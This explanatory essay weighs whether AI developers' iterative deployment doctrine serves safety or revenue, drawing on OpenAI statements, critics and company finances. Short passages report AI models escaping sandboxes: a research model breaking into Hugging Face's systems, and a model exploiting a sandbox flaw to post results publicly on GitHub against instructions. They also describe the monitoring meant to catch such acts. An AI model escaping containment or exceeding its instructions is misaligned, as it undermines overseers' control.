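# Is Iterative Deployment a Safety Strategy or a Commercial Rationale?

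## What iterative deployment is and what it is accused of

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to real users and using what is learned from each release to make the next system safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted it as a principle and defends it as a way of making AI safe, though an outsider might see only ordinary product development. Critics reply that companies that depend on sales and investment would release their models anyway, and that OpenAI came up with a safety argument to justify a business plan it already had. The same questions apply to Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which also release one model after another.

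OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and published its fullest statement of iterative deployment in March 2025.

### From training to general release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the path a model takes, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. The company divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

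Research includes training, in which the developer adjusts a neural network using large amounts of text and practice tasks until it performs well. OpenAI trains its frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no internet connection. Its reason is that it cannot yet rely only on alignment, which means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models broke out of isolation in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

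Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. OpenAI's staff might use a new model for real work through their own version of ChatGPT, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a large jump in risk because it can no longer rely on isolation for protection. It therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, partly by replaying recorded sessions from its coding assistant, Codex. It then monitors everything the model does. What staff see at this stage informs the decision on public release.

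Before external deployment, the model goes through more tests, including automated attacks on its safeguards and, for the most capable models, trials by outside organisations. OpenAI's staff also review the alarms that monitoring raised during internal use. The company publishes the results in a system card, a report that describes a model's tests and known risks.

"Release" can mean several things. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model. In a restricted release, only vetted users or partners can. For example, OpenAI reserves some of its strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for specialists who pass a check. In a staged release, the developer puts out one model in parts, or to widening groups of users, and pauses to watch for harm. These types can overlap. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners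 first, at the request of the US government, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff this was the fastest path to a broad release.

### Who decides

Critics care most about the decision to move a model from internal to external use, because that is when customers get access. OpenAI's rules for this decision are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Other processes cover lesser harms.

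OpenAI staff test a model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has reached a "High" level of capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. The group then reads a second report, on those safeguards, and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend different conditions. The group commits to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

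The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

These rules date from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising them. In the November account, the advisory group still checks decisions and the board committee still oversees them. So the power to stop a release at OpenAI belongs to the board and the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue.

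### The stated aims, and the early practice

OpenAI's March 2025 statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives three aims for iterative deployment.

OpenAI gives three aims for iterative deployment. The first is to understand safety and misuse, since real use exposes threats its researchers had not thought of and so guides work on the next generation of safeguards. The second is to give society time to adapt, since people who meet slightly better systems every few months can adjust their habits and institutions gradually. The third is to let people benefit from AI. The argument depends on the premise that AI progress is continuous, so that lessons from one system carry over to the next. If it is, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

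Spreading benefits may be an excellent reason to release a model, but it is not a safety reason, and it is the aim closest to selling the product. The safety argument has to rest on the aims of learning and adaptation. For learning to count, somebody has to collect the lessons and act on them before the next launch. Society can adapt only if the steps are small and slow enough for it to keep up.

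OpenAI also says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might depart from this policy by deploying only in constrained settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. Altman similarly wrote in an earlier essay, quoted in the forum post *Comments on OpenAI’s Planning for AGI and beyond*, that if the balance of good and harm from deployment shifted, "we would significantly change our plans". Neither passage gives a threshold for these changes.

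Iterative deployment was at first much more cautious than the word "deployment" now suggests. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published months before ChatGPT reached the general public, describes the early practice. From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let outside developers build the model into their own software. It began with private betas, giving a small number of users early access. The company reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. It piloted new kinds of use with a few customers, and held retrospective reviews after safety incidents and big launches.

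One of those pilots shows how the loop can correct a safety policy. OpenAI had worried that propagandists would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, so it limited the length of the model's output. It then let a few customers generate long texts and found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. Staff came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. Because the trial was small, it is good evidence for deploying in steps but weaker evidence for releasing to everyone.

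OpenAI says it ended the waiting list for its API only after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The practice was iterative mostly because it started small. By March 2025 the emphasis had changed. Beatrice Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, noticed that OpenAI's new statement did not mention staged deployment, though OpenAI kept the option of limiting access to more dangerous models.

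More recently, OpenAI has applied the term "iterative deployment" to the use of models inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. Told to post its results only to Slack, the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging single actions as the old controls had, and restored limited access. OpenAI cites the episode as support for iterative deployment, but under the definition used here it is internal deployment. The distinction matters because a company can learn this way without selling anything.

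### Three accusations that need different evidence

Nearly everyone who discusses the doctrine notices that it suits the company. The Decoder, a trade outlet, wrote of the March 2025 statement that learning from hands-on experience "aligns well with their commercial strategy". That is true but settles little, since many sound policies are also profitable. Critics who go further tend to treat three different charges as one.

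The harshest is pretext: the safety argument is a stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, comes near to it. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that the statement felt like "marketing" and was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world". (Even this is a little ambiguous, as people often believe their own excuses.)

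It is harder to show that a company's safety reasons are a pretext when the company openly admits a commercial motive. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI repeated what it had said when it launched its API in 2020, that selling the technology "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". A critic therefore has to show that the people giving safety reasons did not believe them, not just that the company also wanted revenue.

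Motivated reasoning is believing an argument sincerely, but partly because it suits one's interests. *What just happened?*, a forum post about the AI safety field, argues that because the future might unfold in many ways, a person who wants to justify a plan can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps, and outside incentives steer people towards the scenarios that suit them. The post is about how researchers choose their projects, and it criticizes "extremely motivated reasoning" inside AI companies in particular. The same thing could easily happen with release decisions, where the claim that launching now will make a later system safer is very hard to check.

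Critics who make the remaining charge accept that the safety reasons are real and honestly held, but argue that there is no safety veto, meaning that safety evidence lacks the power to stop or delay a profitable release. OpenAI's staff anticipated this possibility in the 2022 post. They wrote that safety work and commercial value often go together, as when customers preferred models trained to follow instructions. But they warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit", and they committed the company to safety research even at a commercial cost.

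Jan Leike, one of the eight authors, left OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint is about the company's priorities, and it does not fit well with the idea that the doctrine was a sham from the start, because he helped to write it down.

People elsewhere in the industry describe something similar. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). That theory might be motivated reasoning. No one has the power to stop the race, and company leaders now partly concede this. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they increasingly believe they cannot safely slow it on their own.

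An invented case may help separate the charges. A company plans to launch a new assistant on a Tuesday, two days ahead of a rival. The week before, its testers report that in 6 of 200 long trial conversations the model talked a user out of seeing a doctor, and they ask for three more weeks to find the cause. The chief executive launches on Tuesday anyway, and writes to staff that the company will learn more from real use than from three weeks of testing.

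If this is pretext, she does not believe what she wrote. Nobody plans to look for such conversations after launch, and she included the sentence in case the memo leaked. If it is motivated reasoning, she believes every word, but she searched the testers' report for flaws and decided that 200 conversations were too few to prove anything. She would never have thought of that objection if all 200 had gone well. If the problem is a missing veto, she thinks the testers are right. She expects some users to be harmed and has engineers ready to search the logs and fix the model, but she launches because waiting would lose a large contract.

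The launch and the memo look the same to an outsider whichever charge is true. Proving pretext would require private messages or testimony from people who were in the room. Private messages wouldn't expose motivated reasoning, because the people writing them would be sincere. Evidence of it would be an uneven standard of proof across many decisions, with good news accepted readily while bad news is sent back for more study. The question of a veto can be answered without knowing anyone's motives, by examining cases where safety evidence conflicted with financial interests and recording which prevailed. More than one charge can be true at once, and different charges can be true of different people in the same company.

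None of them, if true, would show that iterative deployment fails to make AI safer. The imaginary chief executive's engineers may well find and fix the fault, whatever her motive. Safety work can also help a company commercially. OpenAI says it developed its instruction-following models for alignment research, with no commercial purpose, and customers liked them better. Whether the strategy works depends on things other than motive. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that it works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would stay so similar to one another. If he is right, a sincere company would have the same problem. Motive matters more for predicting what a company will do, since one that does safety work only while it is profitable can do a great deal of good and then stop when it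 no longer is.

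## The critics' case: public release serves revenue, market share and fundraising

Critics of iterative deployment argue that the economics of frontier models would lead a developer to release them widely and quickly whatever it believed about safety. The developer pays to train a model before the model has any customers, and the training cost is the same however many people use it. The developer has to recover that cost through sales, and it earns most while no rival offers anything as good.

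### What a week of delay costs

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, wrote in June 2026 that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release (*35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, excerpted in Willison, 2026). After that, he argued, the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and profit margins shrink. He wrote that each further week of delay before release is "eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can balance its books.

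Ball was arguing against the US government's new limits on who could use the newest models, not criticising the companies. The law firm Steptoe reported that the White House approved about 20 organisations to use GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term default. Ball had also just announced, in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was going to build a policy team at the company. He had reason to make delay sound expensive, so the size of the effect is open to doubt, but his argument still clearly describes the motive that critics suspect.

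An example with invented figures shows why a large fixed cost makes launch timing so important. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $200 million a week, after running costs, while it leads the market. A rival will match it 13 weeks after the planned launch date, and after that the first model will earn almost nothing more.

| Delay to launch | Weeks in the lead | Earned while leading | Left after training cost |
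| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 week | 12 | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 3 weeks | 10 | $2.0 billion | Nothing |
| 6 weeks | 7 | $1.4 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Delaying release by one week uses up a thirteenth of the lead but a third of the profit. A chief executive who gave testers the three more weeks they asked for would lose all of the profit.

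The example assumes that the rival's launch date is fixed. If the rival is waiting to copy the model, a later launch delays the rival too, and the lead lasts about as long as before. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that releasing a model can speed up competitors, who may reverse-engineer it or train their own systems on its outputs (distillation). Delay therefore hurts a developer most when competitors are working independently and are close behind.

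In 2026 competitors were close behind. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be clearly in the same class as Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from its subscription plans, citing scarce computing capacity, but it postponed the removal again. Willison attributed the delay to OpenAI's new model.

Falling costs across the industry add to the pressure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the cost drops by about 19% a month. Work that costs a dollar today would cost 53 cents in three months, 28 cents in six and 8 cents in a year.

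Suppose a developer finishes a model in June and holds it until September. If other companies can offer the same performance by then, and they pass their savings on to customers, that performance will sell for about half of what it would have in June.

Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given test score, which doesn't have to change at the same rate as prices or sales, so a month's delay doesn't necessarily cost 19% of a model's revenue. The developer's own running costs fall too, perhaps partly because its engineers spend the month making the model more efficient. Customers may also buy much more when the price drops. Most importantly, an ability that only one company can offer has no cheaper substitute, however fast older abilities are getting cheaper. The estimate helps explain why a lead loses its value so quickly once rivals catch up, but it can't be used to calculate what the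 lead was worth per week.

There is some direct evidence of falling prices. 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a Chinese financial news article from August, reported that OpenAI was cutting the prices of some models to compete with Anthropic and others.

### Users stay longer than models lead

If leads are so short, a company needs something that outlasts them, and Altman thought that was a large user base. In March 2025, the month OpenAI published its fullest statement of iterative deployment, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* asked him whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the site. He expected most models, except those at the very leading edge, to become interchangeable fairly soon.

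He hoped to gain an advantage from a bundle of services that people would sign in to with a personal AI that had learned about them over many years. Someone whose assistant remembers their job, their family and two years of half-finished projects gives up a lot by switching. A developer that reaches such a person first may keep them as a customer long after a rival has built a better model.

What users type is also worth money. The interviewer told Altman that advertisers would pay a lot to reach users who had already said what they wanted. Altman said he didn't like advertisements much and preferred to sell subscriptions, but he did not rule them out. By December 2026 an OpenAI spokesman was telling reporters that the company's advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

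Altman also gave an example of OpenAI losing attention by holding something back. The company had hidden its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, and had kept its strongest models for paying users. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, free model that showed its reasoning, and it became a sensation. Altman called this "a good wake-up call" about leaving room for someone else to have a viral moment. He said it had changed his mind about what to give free users, who would now get GPT-5.

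He added that OpenAI had good reasons for hiding the reasoning, but he didn't give them there. The episode shows that a competitor's success changed what OpenAI decided to release and to whom, but without those reasons it doesn't show that a commercial concern overrode a safety one.

### What the companies earn and owe

OpenAI depends on investors because it spends far more than it takes in. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion, a record for the company, at a valuation of $852 billion. It has also filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and in June was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion.

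Sales grew quickly for most of 2026. By August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, about double the figure at the end of 2025. (Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so it runs well ahead of money already received.)

*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) summarised reports from the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. The Journal's sources attributed this largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the target.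 OpenAI's spokesman replied that the technology's economic potential was still at a very early stage.

This is about as direct as public evidence gets for the critics' claim that launches support valuations. A new model disappointed customers, sales went flat, and investors hesitated. It is one case, and the size of the losses might have deterred investors anyway, but OpenAI's leaders almost certainly noticed the connection. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) described a report that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users.

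Anthropic is in better financial health, and its finances are public because it filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws on the filing and related reporting. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz considered this growth slow for Anthropic and attributed it partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. The company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion of it.

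On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. The company's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

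A company with that much cash could afford to wait a few weeks before a launch. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, roughly six times the cash it held in October, and it can meet that commitment only if sales keep growing.

Anthropic's new shareholders can't simply vote for faster launches. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Commercial pressure on its release decisions would have to come instead from customers, who can leave, and from the need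 to pay for computing.

Anthropic warned investors about its own technology in its S-1 filing, which refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did.

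### How ChatGPT came out

OpenAI's most valuable release, ChatGPT, was partly an accident. Altman told Stratechery that the company finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and planned to launch a chatbot with it. He and a few colleagues then began to worry about introducing the new model and the chat interface together. The combination would feel, to people who had seen neither, like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation alone. They proposed first releasing the interface as a "research preview" running on the older, weaker GPT-3.5.

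Most of the staff opposed the release. They were used to GPT-4 and thought GPT-3.5 would impress nobody. Altman overruled them. He wanted the preview out before the holidays because GPT-4 was then due in January. When he returned from a trip around Thanksgiving, he found that the launch was at most a day away and the product was called "Chat with GPT 3.5". He rejected the name, the team quickly settled on ChatGPT, and they released it that day or the next.

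Parts of this account fit a sincere strategy rather well. Iterative deployment involves breaking one big step into smaller ones, as OpenAI did here, and Altman's reason was how people would react. A product that most of the company expected to flop also seems unlikely to have been a scheme to raise money. But the disagreement he remembers was about whether the model was impressive enough, and he describes no decision that rested on a safety finding. He was also telling the story in 2025, when OpenAI had good reason to remember ChatGPT as a careful step.

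Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would upstage the company by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. According to Roose, they also expected feedback from an early launch of an older model to help them improve GPT-4. If his sources were right, the executives had both commercial and technical reasons to release early, and may never have had to work out which mattered more.

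After ChatGPT launched, each day's surge of users broke OpenAI's servers. Altman said that in six months OpenAI went from "basically not a company to a whole big company", and that nobody there had expected to run a giant consumer business. He also said that before ChatGPT, copywriting was the only field in which developers had built real businesses on GPT-3. By October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

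Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has drawn the wrong lesson from ChatGPT's launch. In its March 2025 statement, the company described ChatGPT as a Rorschach test. People who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps saw the launch as bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz replies that the launch's main effects had little to do with whether progress is sudden or gradual. He calls it a "starting gun" for use of and spending on AI everywhere, and says it brought OpenAI a great deal of capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. He leaves open whether these effects were good or bad on balance.

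This criticism concerns how the doctrine weighs the effects of a release, and it holds even if OpenAI's motives were good. Suppose a launch teaches a developer how people misuse its current model, but also brings in enough money to train a far larger one and frightens three competitors into hurrying. The developer then knows more about misuse, but it has less time to apply what it learned and its next model is a bigger step up. Mowshowitz adds that a company that ships each model as soon as it is ready sets a precedent that encourages others to do the same. OpenAI could answer that the attention ChatGPT drew also showed the public and governments what was coming, which was one of its aims. That is a fair point, but this benefit has to be weighed against the drawbacks Mowshowitz lists, and the statement's Rorschach passage doesn't do that.

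Mowshowitz supports releasing present systems in steps, given proper precautions, and thought most of OpenAI's statement was very good. But he says developers must use the strategy partly to learn when they should stop. A company that has planned its finances around an uninterrupted series of launches would find that condition hard to meet.

### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objects to the company's account of its own past. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for some months because it feared misuse. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI describes this caution as out of proportion to the model's power and attributes it to an old belief that AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, disputed this in posts that Nolan quoted. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative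 deployment because OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution was based on a belief in sudden leaps.

Altman's recollection of GPT-2 is closer to Brundage's account than to OpenAI's. He said in the Stratechery interview that the model was probably safe but OpenAI hadn't known that, and "we wanted society to come along with us". These are the same reasons given today for deploying in steps, and neither involves sudden leaps. He regretted some of the language OpenAI had used and accepted that the company had been too conservative in the past, but said that being a little conservative when you don't know is not a terrible principle.

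Brundage cares about this history because he thinks OpenAI is drawing a rule from it about when to act on safety concerns. If GPT-2 was a false alarm caused by a bad theory, people who raise concerns about a new model look like alarmists, and the company will "just keep shipping" unless they have "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, though he praised most of the statement. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

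The burden of proof matters commercially because evidence about a new model is often unclear. Suppose testers find something worrying in 3% of trial conversations but can't tell whether it would cause harm outside the laboratory. The company waits if it must show that the model is safe, but launches if the testers must show that the model is dangerous. Under the second rule, a company could release everything on schedule for years without ever rejecting a safety finding.

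Brundage's charge fits some risks better than others. The Preparedness Framework already puts the burden of proof on the company for models with "High" capability, but only where the harm could be catastrophic. It doesn't cover emotional dependence, bad medical advice and many other everyday harms, and who bears the burden by default could matter a great deal for those.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, gave Nolan a reason for putting the burden on developers. He said gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". An economist would say that the company collects the revenue from an early launch while other people bear part of the risk, so even with honest and careful leaders it will tend to launch earlier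 than those people would choose.

### Beliefs that follow decisions

A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, comes closest to accusing OpenAI of fitting its doctrine to its plans. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives only its author's views, argues that OpenAI often makes decisions that would be dangerously misguided by its own earlier standards, and that it could justify them only if it had changed its mind about something. The author thinks no reasonable and consistent position could justify the decisions, and calls the result "doublespeak".

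The main example is the word "continuous", which OpenAI's case for learning from each release depends on. In the same statement, the company predicts that AI will change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, and that this transformation will start within a few years. The MIRI author points out that a process can follow a smooth, predictable curve and still be extremely fast. If centuries of change arrive in a few years, each release might be a huge step even if the curve looks smooth, and researchers and the public would have little time to adjust.

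The author also found that OpenAI's 2025 statement leaves out earlier warnings from Altman and the company. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that he was not very optimistic that containment measures such as disconnected computers would stop anything except accidental errors. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI recommends monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes without that caveat. In 2023, the company announced that its existing methods for aligning AI would not scale to superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI doesn't mention this announcement in the 2025 statement. It cites a 2022 experiment, in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in AI-written summaries, as an example of a method that does scale.

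These omissions are real, and they favor OpenAI. But people who learn from experience also change their minds, and OpenAI openly says that it has changed its view of how AI will develop. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless. The MIRI author's reading would have more support if OpenAI had changed its beliefs only after acting against them, and the dates are mixed evidence for that. OpenAI's staff were defending release in steps in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed and while the commercial stakes were small, so the company did not invent the whole argument to excuse its biggest product. But its more convenient account of GPT-2 appeared in 2025, when the commercial stakes were much larger.

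Robert Trager similarly told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for actions that might not meet its past standards, and that it had not shown the new standards were better.

The MIRI author's charge would be weaker if OpenAI's beliefs sometimes changed in ways that cost it money. One apparent case came in September 2026, when Altman told Axios that he suspected OpenAI would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* took this as a promise to release more slowly than the technology allows. It also noted that the warning came soon after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that a company which warns about its products is harder to legislate against. Making such a statement costs OpenAI little money, so it would count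 against the critics only if OpenAI then delayed a launch it could have made.

Jan Leike complained that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had been losing priority to "shiny products" for several years. He co-led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI smarter than people, until he resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune's sources said the team had never received the computing power it had been promised.

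Computing power helps explain how this can happen without anyone deciding against safety. The chips used to answer customers' questions could also run safety experiments, but customers complain at once when they have to wait. A successful launch brings in money for all kinds of research, but serving the new users also takes a lot of staff time and computing power every day. Altman did not dispute Leike's description in his public reply at the time. He said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it.

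### How much the match between doctrine and interest proves

The commercial case for early and wide release is strong, and OpenAI's doctrine suits it. Many critics go no further, but this fit is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. If OpenAI sincerely believed that releasing models in steps made them safer, and this also happened to be profitable, it would publish safety reasons for its launches, launch often, earn a lot and attract investors. So would a company guilty of pretext or motivated reasoning, or one without a safety veto. This evidence therefore can't show which explanation is right, however large the revenue.

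The company's incentives affect how much weight an outsider should give its word. A surgeon who is paid for each operation may be right that a patient needs one, but the patient should want to see the scan. Likewise, a company that loses $13.5 billion in a quarter has a powerful reason to find arguments for release convincing. Its claim that deployment aids safety is therefore weaker evidence than the same claim from someone with nothing to sell, though it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

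Ball also argued that the industry is investing on the assumption of a worldwide market, since nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Sales on that scale require general release, but developers can often learn what they need from a restricted one. A handful of customers were enough to correct OpenAI's worry about long texts from GPT-3. Some failures are so rare that only millions of users will reveal them, and in those cases safety can also justify a wide release. But where a restricted release would have taught the developer as much, money better explains the decision to release more widely.

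The ChatGPT launch offers some support for both the safety and the commercial explanations. OpenAI chose the weaker model and expected little from it, which is consistent with wanting to take small steps. But if Roose's sources were right, OpenAI also hurried the launch, as a company worried about its rivals might.

Financial need also varies between companies and over time, so the commercial explanation can be tested. If money drives release decisions, OpenAI should have been more willing to wait in the summer of 2026, when its sales were climbing, than in December, when a funding round was unfinished and its own share offering was still to come. Anthropic, which is profitable and has $131 billion in hand, should find a few weeks' delay easier to bear than OpenAI does. If Anthropic turned out to be no more willing to wait, something other than a need for cash would have to explain its decisions,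 perhaps the fear of falling behind.

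## The developers' case: release teaches what testing cannot

A sincere company and a self-interested one could make the same argument for releasing models in steps, so the argument is worth examining apart from who profits by it. OpenAI's statements since 2022 fit together roughly like this:

1. AI progress is continuous. Each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, so lessons from it carry over to the next.
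2. Some harms appear only when real people use a system, and no amount of testing beforehand will reveal them.
3. The developer can find those harms after release and apply what it learns before the next system arrives.
4. The harm that people suffer in the meantime is small enough to accept and to recover from.
5. Therefore, releasing each system makes the next one safer than it would be if the developer had kept the earlier ones to itself.

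OpenAI openly defends the claims about continuity and hidden harms. It has written much less about whether the lessons will come in time and whether the harm will be tolerable, though the conclusion also depends on both.

Altman made the case at length in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted to minimise situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". A company that worked in private for ten years and then released something far beyond anything the public had used would need to have foreseen every problem. Altman doubted that anyone could plan so well, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He argued that gradual release lets people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

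OpenAI presents release as an addition to testing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it to the public. He also said OpenAI couldn't anticipate every abuse or failure, so it released models to gradually larger groups and improved them along the way. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, though not its only safety strategy.

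### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

The best published evidence for the argument is probably OpenAI's March 2022 account of roughly its first two years of selling access to GPT-3. Before launch, the company had worried most about influence operations (organised attempts to manipulate public opinion). It designed its usage rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and, for its coding model Codex, malware.

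By 2022 OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, and others were using the model to role-play racist fantasies. Staff had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rare.

We would expect this if the argument is right. Researchers imagining how a language model could be misused will think of propaganda, because governments already produce it, but they are less likely to think of spam advertising miracle cures.

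OpenAI also used some of what it learned in later systems. Its staff found that standard academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse they were seeing, so they built their own measures of toxic output and their own classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm. They then used the classifiers to filter the training data. They admitted filtering GPT-3's data less aggressively than they might have, because they had at first thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product.

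The lesson OpenAI learned from the pilot with long texts was different: one of its existing safeguards, limits on output length, did little good. A company that had not run the pilot might have kept such limits for years and felt safer because of them.

Safety work also turned out to have commercial value. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, the instruction-following model from OpenAI's alignment research, because it stayed on task and was less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. The rate limits that OpenAI introduced to curb spam also helped customers control their spending.

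OpenAI's staff did not expect this harmony to last. They warned that stronger systems might need longer evaluation at the expense of profit, and pointed out that what is good for a user can be bad for everyone else. Their example was fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who sell the copy and may fill the internet with rubbish. This limits what OpenAI can learn from its customers. They will complain about wrong answers, but the people who receive AI-written spam have no account with OpenAI and may not know that an AI was involved.

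The 2022 evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI was reporting on itself, and it gave no breakdown of those hundreds of actors, so outsiders can't tell whether medical spam was more common than propaganda or just more surprising. Clumsy spammers are also easier to catch than a government's professionals, which might make influence operations look rarer than they were.

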